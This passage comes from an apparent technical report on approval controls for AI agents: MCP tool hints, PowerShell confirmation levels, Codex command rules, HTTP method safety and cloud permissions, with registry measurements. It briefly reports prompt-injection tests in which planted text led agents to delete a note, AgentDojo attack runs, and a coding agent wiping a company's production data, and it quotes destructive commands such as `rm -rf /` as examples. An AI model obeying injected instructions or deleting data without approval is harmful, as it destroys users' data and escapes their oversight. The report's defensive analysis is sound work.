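| Overwrite a file that has a saved history | No | Yes | Yes | No | That the user can get the old version back |
| Delete a production database | No | Yes | Yes | No | How much data would be lost, and whether a backup exists |
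| Run any SQL command | No | Yes | No | No | What the particular command does |

Overwriting the file and deleting the database have identical labels, although the user can easily reverse the first and may never recover from the second. The email and the order also have the same labels as each other. Neither deletes or overwrites anything, so a tool's author can honestly label both as non-destructive. A host that warned users only about destructive tools would then send the email without a warning. Under the definition in Yao and colleagues' survey, the email and order tools would both be destructive, so two conscientious authors could easily choose different labels.

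The hints also don't cover compensation or cost. An order that the buyer can cancel for a full refund gets the same labels as a final one, and buying a pencil gets the same labels as buying a car. `openWorldHint` doesn't show who the tool reaches, which could be one colleague or every reader of a public website. It also doesn't distinguish bringing information in from sending it out. The read-only hint helps a little with this, but a read-only web search still sends the search terms to another company.

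The SQL tool has a different problem, which shell tools share. A server attaches labels to a tool, not to each call, so one set of labels has to cover every command the tool can run. If the author labels it for its worst use, the user gets a warning every time the agent looks something up, but labeling it for its most common use leaves the user with no warning about the worst one.

### PowerShell's graded levels

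PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line shell and scripting language, has an older design that handles differences of degree better. Its commands carry a setting called `ConfirmImpact`. Microsoft's *ConfirmImpact Enum* describes the levels as measures of an action's "destructiveness". For example, setting a file's read-only flag might be Low and reformatting a disk High. In Microsoft's *ConfirmPreference* (2006), removing a mailbox from an Exchange mail server is High and stopping a running program is Medium.

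The author of a command declares its level, and the user sets a threshold in a variable called `$ConfirmPreference`. With the levels ordered Low < Medium < High, PowerShell asks for confirmation when

declared impact ≥ user's threshold.

A user who lowers the threshold from High to Medium will therefore see a prompt before stopping a program as well as before deleting a mailbox. Setting it to None turns off these prompts. Newman (2006), writing for the PowerShell team, explains that someone might need to do this because a script may fail if it stops for a prompt when nobody is there to answer.

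This gives the user a choice that MCP's hints don't. An MCP host can warn about destructive tools, but it can't use the hints to warn only about the most destructive ones.

PowerShell's defaults are much more lenient. Microsoft's documentation shows High as the default threshold for a confirmation prompt, and Dent (2019) explains in *Mastering Windows PowerShell Scripting* that commands have a medium impact unless their author declares another level. A command with no declared level therefore runs without a prompt, while under MCP's defaults the host would assume that a similar tool is destructive. PowerShell's default is easier to defend when a person types the command, because that person has presumably already decided to run it, but when an agent chooses the command, it may be that no person has made that decision.

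PowerShell also links the declared level to the command's behaviour. Microsoft's *Cmdlet.ShouldProcess Method* tells developers to declare support for confirmation if, and only if, the command calls a function named `ShouldProcess` before it makes changes. By then the command has its arguments, so the prompt can name the target, as in Microsoft's sample code, which asks the user to confirm deleting a particular file. MCP's hints, by contrast, reach the host before the agent has chosen any target.

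The user still depends on the author to choose a sensible level and put the check in the right place. A single scale can't distinguish spending money from losing data or messaging strangers. The level is also set for the command regardless of what it acts on, so stopping a calculator and stopping a company's database server both count as Medium. Microsoft notes that when someone runs a command on a remote computer, that computer's preferences apply instead of the user's own threshold.

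### Proposals for richer labels

Changes to MCP begin as Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), which become drafts when they gain a sponsor. Several SEPs would fill some of the gaps in the hints.

SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, addresses tools whose risk depends on their arguments. The account belongs to Sam Morrow of GitHub. His example is a tool called `manage_files`, which can read files or change them and so has to carry a destructive label even when the agent only wants to read. Under the proposal, the host could send the server the intended arguments before making the call:

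```json
{
  "method": "tools/resolve",
  "params": { "name": "manage_files", "arguments": { "action": "read" } }
}
```

The server would reply with a definition of the tool for that particular use, here with `readOnlyHint` set to true and `destructiveHint` set to false. The host could then skip the prompt. The ordinary labels would still describe the worst case, and a host that didn't support the new request could rely on them. A host that wasn't going to ask the user anyway could skip the request.

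Connor Peet of Microsoft liked the idea but raised a practical problem. The reply would repeat the tool's list of permitted arguments, and if that list had changed, the arguments the host had just sent might no longer be valid.

The reply would still be a hint, so a dishonest server could lie about each call as easily as about the whole tool. Its accuracy would also depend on how well the server can predict what a call will do, which is easy if one argument is the word "read" but much harder if the argument is a shell command that starts a script. SamMorrowDrums suggests that the same exchange could later carry estimates of the tokens or credits a call will use, but leaves them out of the present proposal. Those estimates would cover only part of what an agent can spend.

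GitHub and OpenAI proposed SEP-1913, on trust and sensitivity, after finding the existing hints inadequate when they ran MCP in their own products. An early version would label the results of a call as well as the tool. A server could mark a whole result, or each item in a list of search results, as sensitive, private, drawn from the open world or possibly malicious. These labels would persist through the session, so a host could restrict outgoing messages more tightly after the agent had read both private data and untrusted content, a combination that makes data theft possible.

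Experimental code by Kapil Sharma of Microsoft (kapil8811), in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, shows how detailed such labels could become. It has categories for health, personal and financial data and for credentials. It also has fields for where data comes from and goes, and for the severity of a call's outcome. These fields would supply some of what `openWorldHint` and `destructiveHint` leave out.

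SEP-1984 proposes a broader set of labels for governance and user interfaces. Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, objected to an early draft because he couldn't see how a host would behave differently when it received the labels. The March 2026 post turned his objection into a test for every new annotation. Three smaller proposals, `secretHint`, `unsafeOutputHint` and `trustedHint`, had no sponsor at that point. Letting servers set `trustedHint` for themselves would raise Spahr-Summers's question again, since an untrustworthy server has an incentive to claim that it can be trusted.

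Companies that deploy agents tend to want more labels, while developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes. An organisation that runs both the host and the server doesn't have to wait for a new standard, because MCP lets it add its own fields to a tool's definition, such as a severity or a maximum price. Other companies' hosts wouldn't recognise those fields.

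None of the proposals had entered the standard by late November 2026. Model Context Protocol's index listed none of them as accepted or final, and the schema still contained only a display title and the four hints. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* of April 2026 allows the group considering the proposals to make recommendations but not binding decisions. In late November, the group's page still listed as open questions whether labels should change between calls and whether results should have labels. The next version of the specification is planned for 30 March 2027. The new schedule requires proposals to be final two and a half months before a release, which would put the deadline in mid-January.

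## How often are those labels present, correct and acted on?

Tool authors can leave out MCP's four hints or get them wrong, and hosts can ignore them.

### How many tools carry labels

The largest count covers 98,291 tools. Trofimov and Novikov copied MCP's official registry, a public directory of servers, on 27 July 2026. It listed 18,688 servers, 9,234 of them with an internet address. They requested a list of tools from each of these 9,234, without calling any tools, and 4,838 returned at least one tool. Of the tools they collected, 74.0% had at least one of the four hints and 61.7% had all four.

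Much of that comes from one publisher, Pipeworx, which runs 1,274 of the servers and supplies 44,227 of the tools (45.0%), each with all four hints. Among the remaining tools, 52.8% have at least one hint and 30.3% have all four.

`destructiveHint`, the label that bears most directly on risk, is both set and meaningful on only 12.9% of tools, and only 3.1%, about 3,000 tools, are marked destructive. Without Pipeworx, those figures are 11.7% and 3.2%. The hint is set on 65.8% of all tools, but most of those are also marked read-only, and the hint has no meaning for a read-only tool.

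The 3% figure counts only tools labelled destructive, so the share that are destructive may be higher. Yao and colleagues listed every tool in 40 server repositories and counted 319 of 1,519, or 21%, as destructive. The gap between 3% and 21% isn't a measure of missing labels, because the samples differ and Yao and colleagues' definition includes sending messages, which the schema's doesn't. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that many destructive tools aren't labelled as such.

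Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, reported worse results from a smaller sample of 400 servers, drawn at random from those that users download from npm, a repository of JavaScript software, and run on their own machines. Afsar tried to start each server once, without repairs or credentials. Of the 400, 195 started, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials, and two were no longer available. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no labels.

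Of the 194 servers in this sample with any tools, 72 had labels on every tool and the other 122 had no labels. An earlier run of the same study found four partly labelled servers, so such servers probably exist but are rare.

A third count, in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools.

| Count | Tools | Share with at least one label |
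|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov, all tools | 98,291 | 74.0% |
| Trofimov and Novikov, without Pipeworx | 54,064 | 52.8% |
| Afsar | 2,766 | 41.2% |
| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* | 1,856 | 17.5% |

Part of the spread comes from sampling. Trofimov and Novikov tried every server with an internet address, while Afsar sampled servers that run locally, and the people who build the two kinds may have different habits. Neither group represents the whole registry. By Afsar's count on 22 August 2026, 49.7% of servers were available only remotely and 43.6% only as installable packages, and the npm servers in the sampling frame came from a group that made up less than a third of the total.

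Choosing well-known servers makes labelling look better. When Afsar ran the same test on 24 hand-picked popular and reference servers, 41.5% of the tools on the servers that started had no labels, compared with 58.8% in the random sample.

A label can also be present without anybody having thought about the tool, as the Pipeworx tools show. One combination of hints (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) accounts for 39.9% of all tools in the census, but only 7.3% when Pipeworx is left out. Trofimov and Novikov describe this combination as the publisher's template. Without Pipeworx, the most common combination is no hints at all, at 47.2%.

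Software can also fill in labels by default. Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.tool_defaults*, from a group at Harvard Medical School, gives each tool general values, which a developer can override for a type of tool, a category or a single tool. The read-only hint defaults to true for database queries. This may well be right for most queries, but the label doesn't show the host whether a person chose it.

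Still, most authors who use hints seem to distinguish between their tools. In the census, 76.7% of servers with several tools and at least one hint use more than one combination of hints.

### Hints compared with reversibility classes

Checking whether labels are correct requires judging each tool independently of its label. Waghmare and Sufi had already done this in their draft registry, which sorts tools into classes from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). They translated MCP's hints into the same classes and compared the results. A read-only tool becomes R0. Any other tool becomes R4 if it is open-world, R3 if it is closed-world and destructive, and R1 if it is closed-world and not destructive. Where a hint is missing, the protocol's default applies. No combination of hints produces R2, the class for compensable actions.

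Of the 536 tools, 481 had hints that could be compared with the registry. The class matched for 363 of these and differed for 118. Under the paper's policy, a host asks for approval from R2 upwards. For 61 of the 118 tools, the hints and the registry lead to different decisions about whether to ask.

| Draft class | Tools compared | Same class from hints | Approval decision differs |
|---|---|---|---|
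| R0 | 303 | 280 | 22, hints add a prompt |
| R1 | 28 | 7 | 19, hints add a prompt |
| R2 | 13 | 0 | 2, hints skip a prompt |
| R3 | 39 | 3 | 4, hints skip a prompt |
| R4 | 98 | 73 | 14, hints skip a prompt |

The overall match rate is 75% largely because the hints match for 92% of R0 tools, which change nothing. For the other classes combined, the rate is 47%. A host relying on the hints would skip approval for 20 of the 150 tools that need it according to the registry, and would request it unnecessarily for 41 of the other 331.

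Ten of those 20 tools are labelled read-only but rated R4. Both the label and the rating could be correct, because R4 also covers disclosure, and a tool can pass information to outsiders without changing anything.

The draft classes can't be treated as correct, because Sufi's own AI-assisted ratings matched only about half of those he reviewed. If his higher ratings for R1 tools were used instead, at least 18 of the 41 prompts that seem unnecessary would be justified, and the hints would wrongly skip approval for at least eight more tools. So nobody yet knows how many of the 118 differences between the hints and the draft classes come from bad hints.

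### Descriptions compared with code

A firmer test is to read a tool's code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares tools' descriptions, the text a model reads when it chooses a tool, with their code. The paper doesn't examine the hints, but descriptions and hints both come from the server, and MCP checks neither against the code.

Shi and colleagues' program collects each tool's description and code, including the helper functions that the code calls. It then prompts a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge whether the two are consistent and, separately, whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, the program prompts the model again to weigh both arguments and decide. Using both questions matters because the wording influences the answer. In a test on real tools, the model caught only 47% of the mismatches when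 the prompt asked just about consistency. It caught them all when the prompt asked just about inconsistency, but 21% of the mismatches it flagged were not real.

The program examined 17,030 tools with usable descriptions from 2,214 servers written in Python. It reported a mismatch for 1,907 tools, or 11.2%, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. Sixty percent of the mismatches came from 183 servers.

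To check these results, two of the researchers independently reviewed 200 tools that the program had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and a third settled disagreements. They found eight false alarms and five missed mismatches. Shi and colleagues report that the program catches 97% of mismatches, but that figure is too high for the full set, in which passed tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one. At a rate of five misses per 200 passed tools, the program missed nearly 380 mismatches among the 15,123 tools it passed. It would then have caught about 83% of the mismatches, and the true total would be closer to 2,200. This estimate is rough because it is based on only five misses, but the program's count is probably too low.

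Not every mismatch is dangerous. The most common kind, at 35.4%, is a description that promises something the code can't do, which may only waste the agent's time. About a quarter of the cases, or some 470 tools, mainly involve side effects that the description leaves out. Several examples bear directly on whether a host should ask first:

- A tool for placing orders on a financial exchange promises that the user must approve each order, but the code submits it without asking.
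- A database tool claims to execute queries "safely" but runs any SQL command it receives and makes the changes permanent.
- A tool that supposedly converts PDF files locally uploads them to an outside service.
- A tool described as repeating a message adds a secret key to its reply.

The order tool is probably the worst for approval, because a host or user who believes the description has a reason not to add their own check. The PDF tool would mislead anyone trying to judge external reach.

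### Whether servers ask before acting

Yao and colleagues examined how often servers use elicitation, MCP's term for asking the user a question through the host. They started with the 17,554 public repositories in the official registry that contained original, active projects in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. They read the code of the 200 most popular and a random 800 of the rest, without running it.

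A rule-based program found 16,711 tools in these repositories and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, using clues such as the word "delete" in a tool's name. The researchers sampled 366 of the flagged tools. Two language models, gpt-6.1-sol and gemini-4-argon, separately classified each tool as destructive or not and identified how it confirmed its actions. They agreed on destructiveness for 89% of the tools and on the confirmation method for 95%, and Claude Opus 5.5 settled the differences. In the final labels, 269 of the 366 tools were classified as destructive.

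The models sorted tools into five tiers. The table shows each tier's estimated share of all destructive tools. Yao and colleagues give 95% intervals for the three largest shares.

| Tier | What the server does by default | Share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Neither asks nor labels the tool destructive | 70% (43–88%) |
| T1 | Labels the tool destructive but doesn't ask | 20% (6–44%) |
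| T2 | Needs a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% (4–16%) |
| T3 | Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise goes ahead | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools (interval 82% to 95%) are in T0 and T1, which have no server-side confirmation. T2 adds little protection, because a tool in that tier may require the argument `confirm=true`, but the model making the call can supply it.

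The human check supports the models' tiers better than their judgment of what is destructive. Two people labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers, and their tiers matched the models' for 58. But the models had counted some reversible or harmless actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive. Yao and colleagues calculate that removing such actions would cut the number of tools labelled destructive by about 12%. The models also assigned the correct tier to every tool in 30 artificial servers and in a set of 24 tools, 20 of which the researchers had altered to fit a known tier.

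The tools that the rule-based program missed are a bigger source of uncertainty. In the 40 repositories that the researchers listed in full, the program failed to flag 83% of the destructive tools. The estimates above correct for this, so they depend on those 40 repositories, which is why the intervals for T0 and T1 are very wide. The combined figure of 90% is more stable, and stays between 87% and 91% if any one of the repositories with missed tools is left out.

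Even servers that use elicitation often don't require the user's answer. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that request the user's confirmation by default before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the request, 30 of them go ahead anyway, 100 accept a confirmation from the model, and only 38 block the action.

### Whether hosts ask, and whether labels matter to them

Hosts could make up for this, but 32 of the 41 open-source hosts that Yao and colleagues examined have no approval step by default. Seven others, including VS Code and Gemini CLI, prompt the user. Qwen Code leaves the decision to a model, and Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, uses the tool's labels to decide.

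An AI coding agent read each host's source code to trace what happens to a call. A second agent, from another company, repeated the work for 20 hosts and got the same result each time. The researchers also ran seven hosts. These behaved as the code suggested, except that the released version of one did not support elicitation.

In 39 of the 41 hosts, marking a tool as destructive changes nothing, because the host either would have prompted anyway or ignores the hint. The two exceptions are Qwen Code, where a model's judgment is involved, and Codex CLI, which prompts unless a tool is labelled read-only and not destructive, or non-destructive and closed-world. A tool without labels therefore gets a prompt in Codex CLI. The read-only hint has slightly more influence, because VS Code skips its prompt for tools that have it.

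Model Context Protocol's March 2026 post says the hints are most commonly used for confirmation prompts, which may be true even if very few hosts use them that way. The post also reports that no host displays the hints in its approval prompts or lets users filter tools by them. According to the post, the nearest equivalent in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on.

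Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 hosts that are finished applications and worked out what would happen under default settings. They weighted the tools to represent the wider registry. The application prompts the user in 31.9% of pairs. A prompt from the server reaches the user in another 2.9%, and the server refuses the call in 0.4%. Qwen Code leaves the decision to its model in 3.9%. In the remaining 60.7%, the call runs without any enforced approval.

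That number depends heavily on which applications are in the sample, because servers rarely request approval. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers it to 47.5%, though the researchers could assess those only from documentation. The figures also count pairs, not users or calls, so an obscure chat program has as much weight as VS Code. They don't reflect users' own settings, such as switching on approvals or choosing "always allow".

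A broader survey found a similar pattern. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, used a language model to classify 1,723 applications on GitHub and found that 37.2% have an approval step that blocks a tool call until the user approves it. They did not check whether this step is on by default, so the share of applications that ask a new user for approval could be lower. In 77.2% of the applications, the user can decide beforehand which servers or tools the agent may use, but the agent can then call any enabled tool with any arguments. A fifth of the applications had neither control.

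Attackers can exploit missing approval. Yao and colleagues planted an instruction in text that agents would read, telling them to delete a note. Four of the five inexpensive models they tested deleted it in 479 of 960 runs.

### Asking unless a tool is labelled safe

If every application followed MCP's cautious defaults and prompted for each tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, the unapproved share would drop from 60.7% to 5.4%. The rest involves tools that the models classified as destructive but whose servers label them safe. Some authors may have chosen these labels in good faith, since the schema allows them to call an email tool non-destructive. Including the tools that the rule-based program missed raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. A host could catch the tools wrongly labelled non-destructive by skipping the prompt only for read-only tools, but it would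 then prompt more often.

However, users would also have to answer a prompt in 82.6% of pairs with a non-destructive tool, up from 32.5%. This overstates the burden for harmless tools in general, because the calculation covers only tools the program had flagged as suspicious. In the broader registry counts, a host that followed the rule would prompt for every tool without labels, which is 26.0% of the tools in Trofimov and Novikov's census (47.2% if Pipeworx is left out) and 58.8% of those in Afsar's draw. Many of those tools presumably only look something up, and an accurate read-only label would remove the prompt for them.

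Changes on the server's side would prevent fewer unapproved runs or cause more refusals. If every application relayed servers' questions to the user, 56.7% of pairs would still run unapproved, because so few servers ask. If every destructive tool instead refused to run without a person's answer, no pair would run unapproved, but 71.0% would end in a refusal, since most applications can't pass the question on. Some of these refusals would come after the user had already said yes to a prompt in the host, because the server can't see what happened there. Yao and colleagues suggest letting a host declare to the server that it obtains human approval, so that the server would need to refuse only when nobody had been asked.

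## How do rule lists of shell commands and API verbs sort actions?

A rule list compares the text of each shell command with prewritten patterns, so it can distinguish between commands that an agent sends through the same shell tool. MCP's hints can't do this because they describe the tool as a whole. Rule lists for web APIs check the type of request or the name of the operation instead.

### Matching the first words of a command

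Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox. When it asks to run one outside the sandbox, it checks the command against a list of rules, a feature that OpenAI's *Rules* still calls experimental. Codex treats a command as a list of words, so `git push origin main` has four. A rule matches commands that begin with the words in its pattern, and the pattern can allow alternatives at any position. For example, one rule in OpenAI's own deployment covers both `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, which show pull requests on GitHub (OpenAI, 2026).

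Each rule also has one of three decisions:

- `allow` runs the command outside the sandbox without asking.
- `prompt` asks the user every time.
- `forbidden` blocks the command without asking.

If the author leaves out the decision, the rule allows the command. This is the opposite of MCP's cautious defaults.

When several rules match a command, Codex applies the strictest decision, so `forbidden` overrides `prompt`, and `prompt` overrides `allow`. Rule writers can easily get this wrong. An unofficial Codex guide on Mintlify, a software documentation platform, gives a sample with two rules. One allows `git status`, `git diff` and `git log`, and the other prompts for anything beginning with `git`, as a catch-all for the rest. But `git status` matches both rules, and the guide itself states that the strictest one wins, so Codex would still prompt the user and the first rule would have no effect.

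To catch such mistakes, an author can store test commands with each rule, some that should match and some that shouldn't. Codex checks them when it loads the file. Matching is literal, so in one of OpenAI's examples, a rule for `gh pr view` matches `gh pr view 7888` but not `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, which also displays a pull request but has an option between `pr` and `view`.

### Chained commands and scripts

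Agents often join several commands into one line. OpenAI's example is `git add . && rm -rf /`, which selects changes for the next commit and then tries to erase the whole disk. If Codex checked only the start of the line, a rule that allows `git add` would let both commands run.

Codex instead splits the line into its separate commands, checks each one against the rules, and applies the strictest result to the whole line. The rule for `git add` doesn't cover `rm -rf /`, so the line doesn't run automatically.

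This works only for simple scripts, in which commands made of plain words are joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If a script contains variables, wildcards, loops, redirection to a file or commands nested inside other commands, Codex treats it as a single command that begins with the name of the shell, such as `bash`, without interpreting it.

OpenAI describes this as conservative behaviour, which is true for `allow` rules, because permitting one command in a complex script doesn't permit the rest. But a `forbidden` rule for a command inside the script doesn't match either. Protection then depends on Codex's approval settings, which determine what happens to a command that no rule covers.

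### A six-line rule file

Five of the eight example calls introduced earlier can run as shell commands. The other three (editing a file, emailing a customer and buying an item) usually go through separate tools. The file below covers some of the five. `cat` displays a file, `rm` deletes files, `psql` sends queries to a PostgreSQL database, and `aws` controls services in Amazon's cloud.

```python
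prefix_rule(pattern = ["cat"], decision = "allow")
prefix_rule(pattern = ["rm"], decision = "prompt")
prefix_rule(pattern = ["git", "push"], decision = "prompt", not_match = ["git pull"])
prefix_rule(pattern = ["git", "push", "--force"], decision = "forbidden")
prefix_rule(pattern = ["psql", "-f", "monthly_report.sql"], decision = "allow")
prefix_rule(pattern = ["aws", "ec2", "describe-volumes"], decision = "allow")
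```

Suppose Codex requests to run each of the five commands outside the sandbox.

| Example call | Command | Matching lines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | `cat notes.txt` | 1 | Runs |
| Deleting a build folder | `rm -r build` | 2 | Prompt |
| Force-pushing to a shared branch | `git push --force origin main` | 3 and 4 | Blocked |
| SELECT query on a production database | `psql -f monthly_report.sql` | 5 | Runs |
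| Deleting a cloud storage volume | `aws ec2 delete-volume --volume-id vol-42` | None | Approval settings decide |

The prompt for `rm -r build` is a false positive if the folder holds only generated files. Adding a rule that allows `rm -r build` wouldn't remove the prompt, because line 2 would still match and the stricter rule applies. The author would have to delete line 2, which would leave other uses of `rm` to the approval settings.

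Line 5 permits only one saved database query, but that query could be a false negative. Suppose it begins with SELECT and calls `close_overdue_accounts()`, a function the company's developers wrote. Codex would run the query without asking, and customers would lose their accounts. The rule matches the file's name, so it also keeps matching if somebody changes the query later.

### What a command's words leave out

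A rule that matches a command's prefix doesn't check anything after it, including flags (options that modify the command). `git branch` lists a project's branches, but with the flag `-D` it deletes one. A rule that allows `git branch` therefore allows both. The rule's author can write a longer pattern for the harmless use, but this causes more prompts when the agent writes a harmless command in a different form.

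Interpreters run code from somewhere else, so a rule that allows `python3` allows every Python program. Ordinary development tools raise the same problem less visibly. Mintlify's guide allows `npm test` and `cargo build` as standard commands, but both can run the project's own code, which the agent may have just edited.

Codex compares whole arguments, and it treats a quoted SQL query in a shell command as one argument. The same guide suggests allowing `psql -c "SELECT"` and forbidding `psql -c "DROP"` (DROP deletes a table). But a real query such as `SELECT name FROM customers` isn't equal to the word SELECT, so neither rule seems to match any useful query. Storing one realistic test example with each rule would have exposed the error.

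Even a rule that could read the opening word would be unreliable, because of functions like the one in the worked example. Waghmare and Sufi conclude more generally that any rule that classifies a call as safer than its default should describe a narrow form known to be harmless, and shouldn't rely on the absence of an obviously dangerous keyword. Their classifier keeps the stricter class whenever an argument is missing or unfamiliar.

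The text of a command may not identify its target. `rm -r "$OUTPUT_DIR"` deletes whichever folder the variable refers to when the command runs. If `settings.txt` is a symbolic link, a file name that points to another location, editing it can change a file in a different folder. Checking these cases requires looking up the target, and some systems use a model to do this.

All of these gaps can cause accidents, and someone who wants to evade a list can also reword a command so that it matches none of its patterns.

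### Safe and idempotent requests on the web

Requests to web APIs use HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages. Each request begins with a method, a word such as GET or DELETE that indicates the request's purpose. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the protocol's core specification, defines two properties useful for sorting requests, safety and idempotence. A method is safe if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the client neither asks for nor expects any change on the server. Idempotence has the same meaning as in MCP's hints.

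| Method | Typical use | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | Fetch a page or record | Yes | Yes |
| PUT | Create or replace a record | No | Yes |
| DELETE | Remove a record | No | Yes |
| PATCH | Change part of a record | No | No |
| POST | Whatever the server has defined | No | No |

The last two columns follow IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), the official list of methods.

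HTTP defines GET as safe so that programs can fetch pages without a person supervising each request. A search engine's crawler follows every link it finds, and a browser may load a page before the user clicks on it. Neither would be possible if following a link could delete something. Fielding and colleagues also recommend that software distinguish safe from unsafe methods when presenting actions to users, so that they know an action is unsafe before it happens. An agent's approval prompt likewise alerts the user before an unsafe action.

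DELETE is idempotent, so a program can safely retry it after a lost connection, but the first request may have destroyed the only copy of the data. Under the HTTP specification, DELETE removes the link between an address and what the server offers there. The server may keep or destroy the underlying data, so the method alone doesn't determine whether data is lost.

A host that relies on the method also has to trust the server. Some websites put an action into the address, as in `page?do=delete`. The specification requires the site's owner to disable such an action when it arrives by GET, but the protocol doesn't enforce this. Other side effects of GET are legitimate, such as the charge to an advertiser that often results from fetching a page through an advertisement.

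Like MCP's read-only hint, HTTP's "safe" label for methods covers changes and not disclosure, so a host can't use it to judge external reach. GET is a safe method, but the address of a GET request may contain personal details, which the receiving server can record.

### When every request is a POST

POST covers submitting a form, publishing a message, creating a record and anything else a server's developers choose. Many POST requests only look something up. Developers often use POST for long searches because servers limit the length of a URL. Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026) point out in *The HTTP QUERY Method* that nobody can recognise such a request as a harmless search without knowing the server.

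GraphQL, a language for requesting data from APIs, normally uses POST both for queries, which read data, and for mutations, which change it. In a draft specification, GraphQL (2022) requires every server to accept POST for both and forbids servers to require a different address for each. Mutations can't use GET. According to GraphQL's *Serving over HTTP*, support for GET is optional for queries, so a program that has to work with any server will use POST for both.

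The two requests below, written for an imaginary cloud provider, have the same method and address, but the first lists storage volumes and the second deletes one. A coding agent wiped the production data of PocketOS, a software company, through this kind of deletion.

```text
POST /graphql    {"query": "query { volumes { id name } }"}
POST /graphql    {"query": "mutation { deleteVolume(id: 42) }"}
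```

A rule that matches on POST would either prompt for both or let both run. To separate them, the host has to read the request body. Searching it for the word "mutation" is a crude test, because one request can contain several operations and use a separate field to select which one runs. The host would also need a list of each service's mutations, since renaming a volume and deleting it are both mutations.

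A June 2026 specification by Reschke and colleagues partly solves this problem by adding a method called QUERY, which carries a body like POST but is safe and idempotent by definition. A host could allow QUERY requests as readily as GET requests, trusting the server to the same degree. This helps only with services that adopt QUERY, and a POST to any other service remains ambiguous.

### Read, write and delete in cloud permissions

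Cloud providers sort operations so that customers can control what each account may do. Azure (Microsoft's cloud), AWS (Amazon's cloud) and Kubernetes (software for running programs across many computers) sort operations differently.

| System | Groups or verbs | Where deleting belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | read, write, delete, action | In its own group |
| AWS | List, Read, Tagging, Write, Permissions management | In Write, with creating and modifying |
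| Kubernetes | get, list, watch, create, update, patch, delete, deletecollection | Under one verb for a single object and another for a whole collection |

Azure's permission groups largely follow HTTP methods. Microsoft assigns GET to read, PUT and PATCH to write, and DELETE to delete. It assigns POST to "action", which covers custom operations such as restarting a virtual machine. Because POST is ambiguous, the "action" group is too.

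AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* puts creating and deleting a storage bucket (a container for files) at the same level, Write. A host that relied only on these levels could not let an agent create buckets freely and still ask before it deleted one. AWS has a separate level for changes to access rights, which it advises customers to restrict or monitor. That level is also useful for deciding when to ask for approval, because an agent that can change permissions may be able to give itself more.

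Kubernetes divides deletion more finely than the other two. It has separate verbs for removing one object and removing all the objects in a collection, so an administrator can permit the first without the second. The names of its reading verbs are less informative. The Kubernetes documentation warns that `list` can return objects' full contents, not just their names, and those contents can include stored passwords. The other rule that OpenAI published from its own deployment allows `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` and `kubectl logs`, for inspecting Kubernetes while debugging. The rule prevents changes, but whether the agent can see secrets depends on what the user's account can read.

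An operation's name can also be a misleading guide to its level, because AWS assigns levels to operations individually. `GenerateCredentialReport` counts as Read, although its name suggests creating something, and `GetAccountSummary` counts as List, although several other "Get" operations count as Read. A host that copied AWS's assignments would sort these operations more accurately than one that relied on their names.

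Unlike rules for shell commands, cloud permissions work the same however the agent words the command, because the provider checks the operation it receives after the shell has filled in every variable and run every script. But these checks depend on the account's rights, which may be far broader than the task requires, and the provider normally allows or refuses the operation without asking the user.

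### How much a read/write rule catches

Waghmare and Sufi used recorded agent runs to test the simplest verb-based rule, which prompts the user before any write. Some of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. In 29 of the AgentDojo runs, the attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the call responsible. The rule would have prompted the user before that call in 18 of the 29.

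In the remaining 11 cases, the result depends on how one classifies fetching a web page, which is a read by its verb but can disclose private data. The researchers' own method accounts for this. Once the agent has read any data, it must ask before any call that could send data to a destination not on an approved list. This rule would have stopped the responsible call in all 29 cases.

The stricter method's extra coverage would have added only nine prompts across 1,209 harmless runs, for a total of 1,904 compared with the read/write rule's 1,895. Both methods average about 1.6 prompts per run, or more than one for every five calls, which is enough to encourage users to approve prompts without reading them. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model. A replay also can't show how a user would have answered or what the agent would have done next.

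### Why hosts still use lists

Checking an action against a list only requires comparing words, so it takes almost no time and costs nothing per call. The list gives the same answer to the same command every time. People can also inspect it before anything runs. In Codex, `codex execpolicy check` takes a proposed command and returns the decision and every rule that matched. If a bad command gets through, the list's author can find and correct the rule that allowed it.

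Persuasive text also cannot change how a rule list sorts a command. An attacker who plants text in a web page may lead a language model to classify a deletion as routine, but a rule that matches commands beginning with `git push` will still match them. This matters most for actions that an organisation never wants an agent to take.

Users can be persuaded to make a rule list too permissive. When Codex asks for approval, it may propose a rule that would allow similar commands in future, and OpenAI advises users to review the proposed pattern carefully. A user who accepts `git` when the task needed only `git status` approves many other git commands as well. Rules can also come with a project's files, but Codex loads them only if the user has marked the project as trusted, so an untrusted download can't set its own permissions.

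### Lists of permitted and forbidden commands

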